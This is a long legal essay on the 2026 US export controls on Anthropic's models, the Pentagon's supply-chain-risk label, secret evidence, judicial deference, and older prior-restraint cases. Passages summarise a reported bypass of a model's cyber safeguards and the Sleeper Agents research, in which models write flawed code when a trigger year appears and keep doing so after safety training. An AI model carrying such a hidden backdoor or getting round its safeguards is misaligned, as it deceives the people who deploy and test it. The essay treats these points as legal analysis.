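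Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. An engineer on a work visa may therefore need a licence to see a design that a colleague with a green card can see without one.

BIS can act quickly against one company by sending a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence. Public restrictions often follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

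Companies have good reason to be cautious. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged export violations, which BIS blamed on screening software that caught a forbidden recipient only if the name matched exactly. FedEx then argued that it shouldn't be liable for helping with illegal exports it didn't know about, and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, 2022). An AI company that tried to block foreign users and missed some would run a similar risk, which helps explain why Anthropic blocked everyone.

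### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and fewer customers had it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials had helped test Fable before its release, and that a person close to the company told Reuters the officials had approved it.

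Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to supply either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models, but gave no evidence.

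The dispute was about a reported way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow method that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Specialists could have tested much of this in days by giving Fable and competing models the same task.

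It isn't clear who in the government had done so. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a member of Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, S&P Global reported. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations and ask whether unrestricted models had the same ability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

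Anthropic complied and negotiated. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick let it supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees on 26 June, but reserved the right to adjust the requirements "should circumstances change". He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic brought Fable back with filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and diverted some routine coding to an older model. Anthropic also promised officials access to future models before release.

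### Is using a hosted model an export?

Governments have applied export rules to information before, including American encryption code in the 1990s and a Dutch scientific paper on bird flu. In those cases, someone wanted to share the code or the paper itself, whereas a customer of a hosted model sends questions to the company's servers and receives only answers. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item, not a service that anyone can use at any time.

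Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the model. The weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them, possibly including the people best able to fix the problem.

Some answers, such as working attack code, might also count as controlled technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown points out that he didn't identify any controlled item they would help someone make or use. A letter restricting only particular kinds of answers would have been much easier to defend.

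Commerce's claim to control all foreign access is the hardest to support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to the Harvard Law Review, under a 2016 rule potential access to technology alone isn't a release either. The deemed-export regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with much effort, work out the source code from it.

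The government's best reply is that foreign users could distill a model, which means using its answers to train a copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The risk is a serious reason to control heavy use by a foreign laboratory, but a weak reason to cut off a Canadian programmer. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited also covers particular countries, while his letter covered all foreign citizens except U.S. permanent residents.

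Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. They argue that Congress wouldn't need to grant the department this power if it already had it. The argument is sensible, but the appeals court in Washington rejected a very similar one in 2022.

### What a judge could have reviewed

Someone harmed by an ordinary agency decision can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge review the officials' powers, procedure, evidence and reasons. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of the U.S. Code's title on war and national defence, exempts export control from most of this review. The exceptions include fines, which require a hearing first. A company that defied the letter might therefore have got a fuller review than one that obeyed, but it would also have risked prosecution.

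| Objection | Ordinary agency decision | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence doesn't support it | Reviewable | Not reviewable |
| The agency broke its own regulations | Reviewable | Probably not reviewable |
| The agency misread the statute | Judge decides afresh | Only if it plainly broke a clear limit |
| The order violates the Constitution | Reviewable | Reviewable |

The middle rows come largely from the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce put Changji, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 for allegedly using forced labour, which Changji denied. The act names reasons for listing a company, such as terrorism and weapons programmes, but mentions human rights only in a different provision, so Changji argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

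Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, accepted that although the act excludes ordinary review, courts can still hear a claim that an agency exceeded its statutory power. But Changji had to show that Commerce had broken a "clear and mandatory" limit, and Katsas compared its claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The act also lets the department take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit, and he found that this covered listing human rights abusers.

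Changji also relied on a regulation that requires "specific and articulable facts" before a listing. The court doubted that a breach of a regulation could ever support this kind of claim, and it refused to examine the facts. Changji also cited a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the reasons for a listing. The court held that an unenacted bill can't create a clear limit on an agency.

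A challenge to the June letter would have met the same obstacles. The seriousness of the flaw is a question of fact, the meaning of "release" depends mainly on Commerce's own regulations, and the Remote Access Security Act was only a bill. The four members of Congress raised a more promising point when they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires before controlling an emerging technology. A judge could check whether officials had done so without understanding the model. Commerce would probably have answered that its general powers were enough, as they were in Changji's case.

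Changji might do slightly better today. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects more litigation as a result for agencies like BIS, which rely on broad terms such as "national security". But *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, including a section that doesn't apply to export control, so its effect here is uncertain. The Supreme Court also repeated the Hail Mary comparison with approval in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

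The bar does not apply to constitutional claims. FedEx also argued that punishing it without fault denied it due process, and the trial judge rejected that claim on its merits. Anthropic could have complained that it had 90 minutes' notice and only verbal evidence. If it had won, it might have gained the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, as the wind farm company did in *Ralls*, but it would not necessarily have got its models back.

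Anthropic could also have alleged retaliation, as it did successfully against the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The government could have replied that it acted in response to a security demonstration and lifted the controls after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. A judge would have had to decide which motive mattered, as courts regularly do in employment cases.

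### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US on 23 June. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the export act and the emergency powers act. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to Stanciuc, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

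Legion was a well-chosen plaintiff because the order itself cut off access for Legion's developers in Canada. A customer with only American staff would have faced the objection that Anthropic had chosen to block it.

The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before a judge ruled on the question it raised. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the question was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

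Legion could have tried to continue, because a defendant can't always make a case moot by stopping the challenged conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it wouldn't put him back based on current information. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case wasn't moot, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't do the same thing again. Lutnick's withdrawal was similarly qualified, since it referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models.

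There is also an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur. The Washington appeals court generally treats anything under two years as short enough, so 18 days would easily qualify. Legion would have found it harder to show that a new order was likely to cut off its own developers. Once Fable was working again, it also had little reason to pay lawyers to pursue the question.

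### The secret review rules

The government has since turned to a voluntary system. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before anyone else. The White House said in August that it had finished the detailed framework but wouldn't publish it, although it isn't classified. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the framework covers models whose code developers don't make public. If so, it leaves out the release of model weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

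Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the text, the participants and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September. It argues in its complaint that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." This is a much easier case for a judge than Legion's. Anyone who doesn't receive the records they requested can sue, the agency has to justify each refusal, and the judge decides afresh and can read the documents in private. The bar on review doesn't apply, because section 4821 doesn't list the Freedom of Information Act among the provisions it excludes. The government can still withhold some material, such as companies' confidential business information.

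In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September. It warned that new models were already passing through the secret review. All the court papers on its case page date from the day it sued. If it wins, the public will learn the rules. But a developer that joined voluntarily will still have little to challenge, and a company left off the list of trusted partners may have no order to challenge.

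### Faster than a court

The appeals court ruled on Changji's request for a preliminary injunction 727 days after Commerce listed the company. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order in a day or two, so the short duration alone wouldn't have prevented a ruling. But Anthropic would normally have had to show that it was likely to win, and it probably couldn't have done so under the statute. A quick order to disclose the unclassified evidence was more realistic.

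Speed can also benefit the public. If the flaw had been as grave as Sacks said, a month of hearings would have left it open to attackers, and officials could lift the block on a hosted model once they were satisfied. The block did harm, most of it temporary, to Anthropic, to customers like Legion and to defenders, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access while it was testing the models.

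The terms on which the order ended will last longer than the order itself. Anthropic accepted stricter filters and earlier government access to its models while it was trying to get them back online. No judge has considered whether Commerce could have required either, and Anthropic is unlikely to ask a court to decide because it agreed to both.

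## Secret evidence and deference to security officials

Congress has stopped judges from weighing the evidence behind most export-control orders, but they can review many other decisions that officials make on security grounds. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's declaration that Anthropic was a risk to the military's supply chain. A trial judge in San Francisco held on 27 August that he had broken the law, and an appeals court in Washington held on 25 September that he hadn't. Few other cases show how two courts treat the same officials' claims about the same AI model.

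### From contract dispute to security finding

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. It cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month check, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude too unreliable to choose targets by itself.

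On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for industries essential to defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

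The written risk assessment came the following Monday. It was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the full determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

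### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. Both require him to determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that challenges under the newer law go straight to the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

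| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Company's right to respond | None in the statute, so the Constitution decides | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |
| Also under review | Trump's ban across all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Nothing else |
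| Who decided | One trial judge, Rita Lin | Three appeal judges, two votes to one |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The older law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress was worried about hidden attacks, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't carrying one out. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but the file contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

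The newer law also begins with sabotage and malicious functions, but it adds extracting data and "otherwise" manipulating a product to disrupt its use. In the opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk of this kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's discussions of the law suggest it had other threats in mind. The law applies to "any person," so the risk need not come from an enemy, but that wording doesn't settle whether a supplier manipulates a product by building it to refuse certain jobs and telling the customer so.

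### What Anthropic could control

The courts emphasised different facts about how Claude works. In the case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, two Anthropic executives swore that once the company hands over a finished model, it can't see the Pentagon's questions, alter the model or switch it off. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two banned uses because they were only contract terms.

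The government offered no evidence against any of this. On 17 March Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off, before or during an operation. He dropped the claim in his next statement, a week later. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version with a hidden fault. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

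She also noted that the government had given no reason to think its own testing would miss such a fault. The government could have cited Anthropic's research. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would probably not have seen it. That evidence would have weakened Lin's point about testing, but it wouldn't have helped the government explain why it feared only one supplier.

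Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic does before delivery. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and he noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Lin had read about what seem to be the same events and thought them minor. The refusals she considered affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised questions about the operation with another supplier, and Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that the company didn't object.

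Both accounts of the technology can be true. Anthropic can't access a model it has delivered, but it does decide in training what the model will tend to refuse, and nobody can test every request in advance. A general may reasonably not want a tool that might refuse an order in combat, but that's a reason to buy a different one. The label implies a fear of sabotage, which fits badly with a concession recorded in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley. The Justice Department accepted that, under the older law, contractors could still use Claude to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems.

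### Reasons and motives

Lin had more evidence of motive than of risk. In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. The day after he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. The government kept discussing joint work on Mythos. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She could reach that conclusion from dates and emails, without taking a view on machine learning.

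The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech. The court was reviewing only the exclusion, so it didn't have to defend the much wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced online. The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The judges also disagreed about fairness. Lin held that the company should have seen the unclassified reasons before it was excluded, citing a Washington court ruling from nine days earlier that required this for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. Katsas held that prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards were enough.

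The Washington judges had shown their reluctance from the start. When they refused in April to suspend the exclusion, they called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented. Presidents of the same party appointed all three, so party alone doesn't explain the split.

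Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees that the words "national security" can't end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This criticism is strongest against her reading of the refusals, but it doesn't rebut her findings about the missing steps or the false claim of remote control.

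Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier preliminary order had been on hold until the Washington court ruled. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the newer law, but it can't enforce the wider bans.

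### When only one side can see the evidence

The government filed its whole record publicly in the San Francisco case, so Anthropic's staff could read Michael's memo and point out its errors. If he had sent the memo to the judge privately, she would have read its claim that the company could shut Claude down in the middle of a battle, and nobody who knew better could have corrected it.

Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence even from the judge. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it to the judge, so he treated negligence as proved and awarded damages. The Supreme Court reversed, six votes to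 three, without reading the report.

Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the evidence and formally claim the state secrets privilege. The judge then decides whether disclosing the evidence poses a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The more a party needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim, but no need can overcome a valid one. A judge who is satisfied that the danger exists shouldn't insist on seeing the evidence.

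In 2000 a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report on the internet. It described mistakes by the crew and a fire-prone engine that lacked the heat shields the Air Force had ordered. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force hadn't defrauded the Supreme Court, because it might honestly have feared revealing details of the aircraft and its mission. That may be right, but it makes the case more troubling, since officials can overstate the need for secrecy without lying.

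The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, so an AI company can't invoke it to protect its own secrets. But officials can intervene in a private lawsuit to assert it. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five because it saw no way to hold a trial without risking the disclosure of state secrets. A plaintiff trying to stop the release of a model that intelligence agencies had tested, or were using, could have the case dismissed for the same reason.

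Criminal defendants get more protection than civil litigants. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 requires a defendant to give notice of any classified material he plans to reveal. The judge holds a closed hearing on whether it's relevant, and prosecutors can offer a summary or admit certain facts instead, provided the defendant can defend himself substantially as well as he could with the original material. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still won't disclose the material, she can dismiss the charges. The government can therefore lose its case by keeping evidence secret, whereas in a civil case secrecy usually hurts whoever needed the evidence, however good their claim.

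Congress could extend the same approach to civil suits over AI models, where a judge can usually work from a model's test scores without seeing the dangerous tasks.

Courts also accept evidence from one side in private, as the judge did in the 1979 *Progressive* case about the hydrogen bomb. American judges allow this in some security cases, such as the listing of terrorist organisations. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret evidence and challenges it for the excluded party, but usually can't discuss the case with that party afterwards. Parliament extended this safeguard to civil cases generally in 2013. A special advocate could catch a contradiction between two documents, but without a cleared engineer to help, she would probably have missed Michael's mistake about remote control.

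Judges can sometimes decide a case without secret evidence. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't read. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law using only the public record, which described how much data the app collected on 170 million Americans and how Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand it over. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

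The justices asked only whether officials had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, a lenient test that didn't require proof that China had taken the data. President Trump then postponed enforcing the law throughout 2025, which suggests some caution about urgent predictions. But if public evidence can justify a decision that large, officials who want to block an AI model should have to try it before turning to secret evidence.

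### When officials deserve to be believed

Judges often accept security officials' factual claims because officials are supposed to know more. In *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), the law professor Robert Chesney argues that a judge should check whether that is true for the claim at hand, including whether officials had better information or expertise and whether they used it. Officials also have a stronger claim to deference on predictions than on past events, which courts are used to reconstructing.

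In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's view that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The army's report had alleged illicit radio signalling to enemy ships. Other federal agencies had investigated the allegation and found it false, and government lawyers knew this but didn't tell the justices.

Applied to Anthropic, Chesney's approach separates claims that the two courts tended to treat together. Whether the company can switch off a deployed model is a present fact that the Pentagon could have checked with its own technicians, so its claim deserved little deference. Whether a commander can tolerate occasional refusals is a military judgment, about which the Pentagon knows far more than a judge does. Whether Anthropic would secretly poison a future model is a prediction about people, and the Pentagon's evidence for it was some newspaper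 stories and a contract dispute.

A rough calculation shows why the homework matters. Suppose officials are right 85 per cent of the time when they have studied the evidence and 40 per cent when they haven't, that they skip the work in 30 per cent of cases, and that a judge deciding alone is right 65 per cent of the time. If she always defers, the chance of a correct result is

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.715.

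If she defers only when officials have done the work, and otherwise decides for herself, it is

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.79.

The numbers are invented, and the gain depends on whether the judge can tell careful work from padding. A thick file can hide the fact that the decision came first. Still, she needs much less technical knowledge to see that a risk assessment was written after the decision it was supposed to support than to assess the risk herself.

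In *Ethyl v. EPA* (1976), two judges of the Washington appeals court disagreed about whether judges should study technical evidence for themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, on evidence that was suggestive but disputed, and the court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge David Bazelon thought that judges who study the technical merits themselves are dangerously unreliable. He wanted them to insist instead on a process in which critics can challenge the evidence and officials must answer. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges have a legal duty to learn whatever science they need to tell whether those answers make sense. The agency turned out to be right. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as refiners used less lead.

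The Supreme Court limited Bazelon's approach two years later, when it held in *Vermont Yankee* that judges usually can't impose procedures beyond those the law requires. Lin didn't need to impose any, because Congress and the Pentagon had already prescribed the steps Hegseth skipped. Leventhal's approach helps more when officials have followed every step, since a judge then needs to know something about the models to spot a bad reason, as Lin did with the "black box" argument.

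The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent because the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and offset it with cautious estimates elsewhere. The Court held that judges should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The United States still has no permanent storage site for waste from its nuclear power stations, so the assumption has not been tested.

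The government's lawyers borrowed that phrase when they told Lin to be "most deferential" to the Pentagon. The nuclear commission had held hearings, compiled a long record and explained how it dealt with the uncertainty, while the Pentagon had produced four pages in one working day. Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts defer to a scientific judgment that an agency has made, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had made one.

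In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on questions of law but noted that judges must still review officials' factual findings leniently. Whether Claude refuses certain requests is a question of fact, but judges must decide for themselves whether a supplier "manipulates" its product by training in a refusal, because that is a question of law. The answer affects every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse something. If judges read "manipulates" broadly, the safeguards that make a dual-use model fit for release could count as a supply-chain risk once the government becomes a customer.

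### How European judges would review a block

The European Union gives the first decision to a regulator, the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) under the AI Act of 2024. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

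A developer can challenge a decision at the EU's General Court. The judges can change a fine as they see fit, but when they review a complex technical assessment, they mostly look for clear ("manifest") errors, misuse of power and procedural unfairness.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how lenient judicial review can be. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed for fear that it would breed resistant bacteria in people. The court upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't justify it. It held that politicians could depart from the scientists' opinion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality, and that they could act before the danger was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical one. The judgment came almost four years after the ban, which stayed in force throughout.

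Three years later, in a merger case, the EU's highest court made the test stricter. The Commission had blocked Tetra Laval, a maker of drinks cartons, from buying a maker of bottling machines because it predicted that the combined company would abuse its position. The court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the prediction. The Commission lost because its evidence could not. A judge can apply that test to a forecast about an AI model by asking whether the Commission tested the right version and what it did with results that contradicted the forecast.

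The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg also gives officials less latitude to rely on secrecy. In 2013 it struck down EU sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of financing terrorism, because the authorities hadn't produced evidence for the allegations. Authorities can ask judges to keep material from the other side, but the court decides whether the reasons for secrecy are good and how much weight to give evidence the person couldn't answer.

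Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the Anthropic dispute couldn't have taken this form in Europe. The AI Act wouldn't have governed it, because the Act excludes military and national security uses, which member states control. In a civilian release case, however, the Commission would have the right to examine the model before deciding, and a developer could challenge a four-page justification on the grounds that it ignored the test results.

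## Court rulings on publishing weapon designs, ciphers and security flaws

Judges were deciding whether people could publish dangerous information long before large AI models existed. The disputes concerned encryption software, a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, research on faulty chips, and files for 3D-printing a pistol. Enough time has passed to see what those rulings achieved, but it is too early to tell for the AI cases of 2026.

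### Prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a legal ban on speech before it is published. Such a ban keeps readers from seeing the material, often before anyone has tested the claim that it's dangerous. Punishment after publication requires a trial, and by then readers have seen the material. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. The Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

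In June 1971 the New York Times began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government obtained a temporary order that stopped the articles for 15 days. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *New York Times Co. v. United States* 17 days after the first article appeared. It held, by six votes to three, that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" that it's unconstitutional, and that the government hadn't overcome it.

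The nine justices each wrote an opinion and did not agree on a test. Later judges often borrow Justice Potter Stewart's standard, which would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. The ruling still looks right. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

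Alexander Bickel, the law professor who represented the Times, had to say during the case whether a ban on publication could ever be justified. He said he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Eight years later, the government went to court to block an article about the hydrogen bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. Over six months he visited weapons plants with official permission, interviewed staff and figured out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, wanted to print his article to show that nuclear secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. In February 1979 an editor sent the text to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help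 rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data about the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who works it out. Morland's own deductions could therefore be secret as soon as he wrote them down. The act also lets the government ask a judge for an injunction, which no statute did in the Pentagon Papers case.

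The local judge was a friend of the magazine and recused himself, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. He took the technical evidence as sworn written statements and heard no witnesses, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American bombs, supported the government and said that the public literature didn't reveal the design in the article. Theodore Postol, a physicist at a government laboratory, supported the magazine and said that any competent physicist could derive the design from an encyclopedia entry.

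In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren considered appointing a neutral panel of experts but decided it would only add to the opinions on both sides. He accepted that the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that a country would also need a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends, and he saw no reason why the public needed such details to debate nuclear policy.

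He then compared the two possible mistakes and called the difference between them the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would infringe important rights, but people could later correct the error. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, before ruling he gave the parties a few hours to accept mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer. They didn't agree, and he issued the injunction that day, 26 March.

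Warren considered how bad a nuclear war would be, but not how much his order would reduce the probability of one. That reduction, the ΔP of the Hand formula, would be close to zero if any country able to build the weapon could also find the design elsewhere. The German judges in the collider case avoided this mistake by requiring coherent evidence of danger. Warren did have much better evidence than the collider's critics, since hydrogen bombs existed and the article described one.

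### What the lawsuit gave away

The government could get its injunction only by stating under oath that Morland was right. Warren noted that the public literature suggested several possible designs. His published findings then showed that the article was accurate and the other public accounts weren't, so anyone who obtained a draft would know to trust it. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator in April that the government's statements had confirmed the design. The Department of Energy then classified their letter, but a Berkeley student newspaper printed it.

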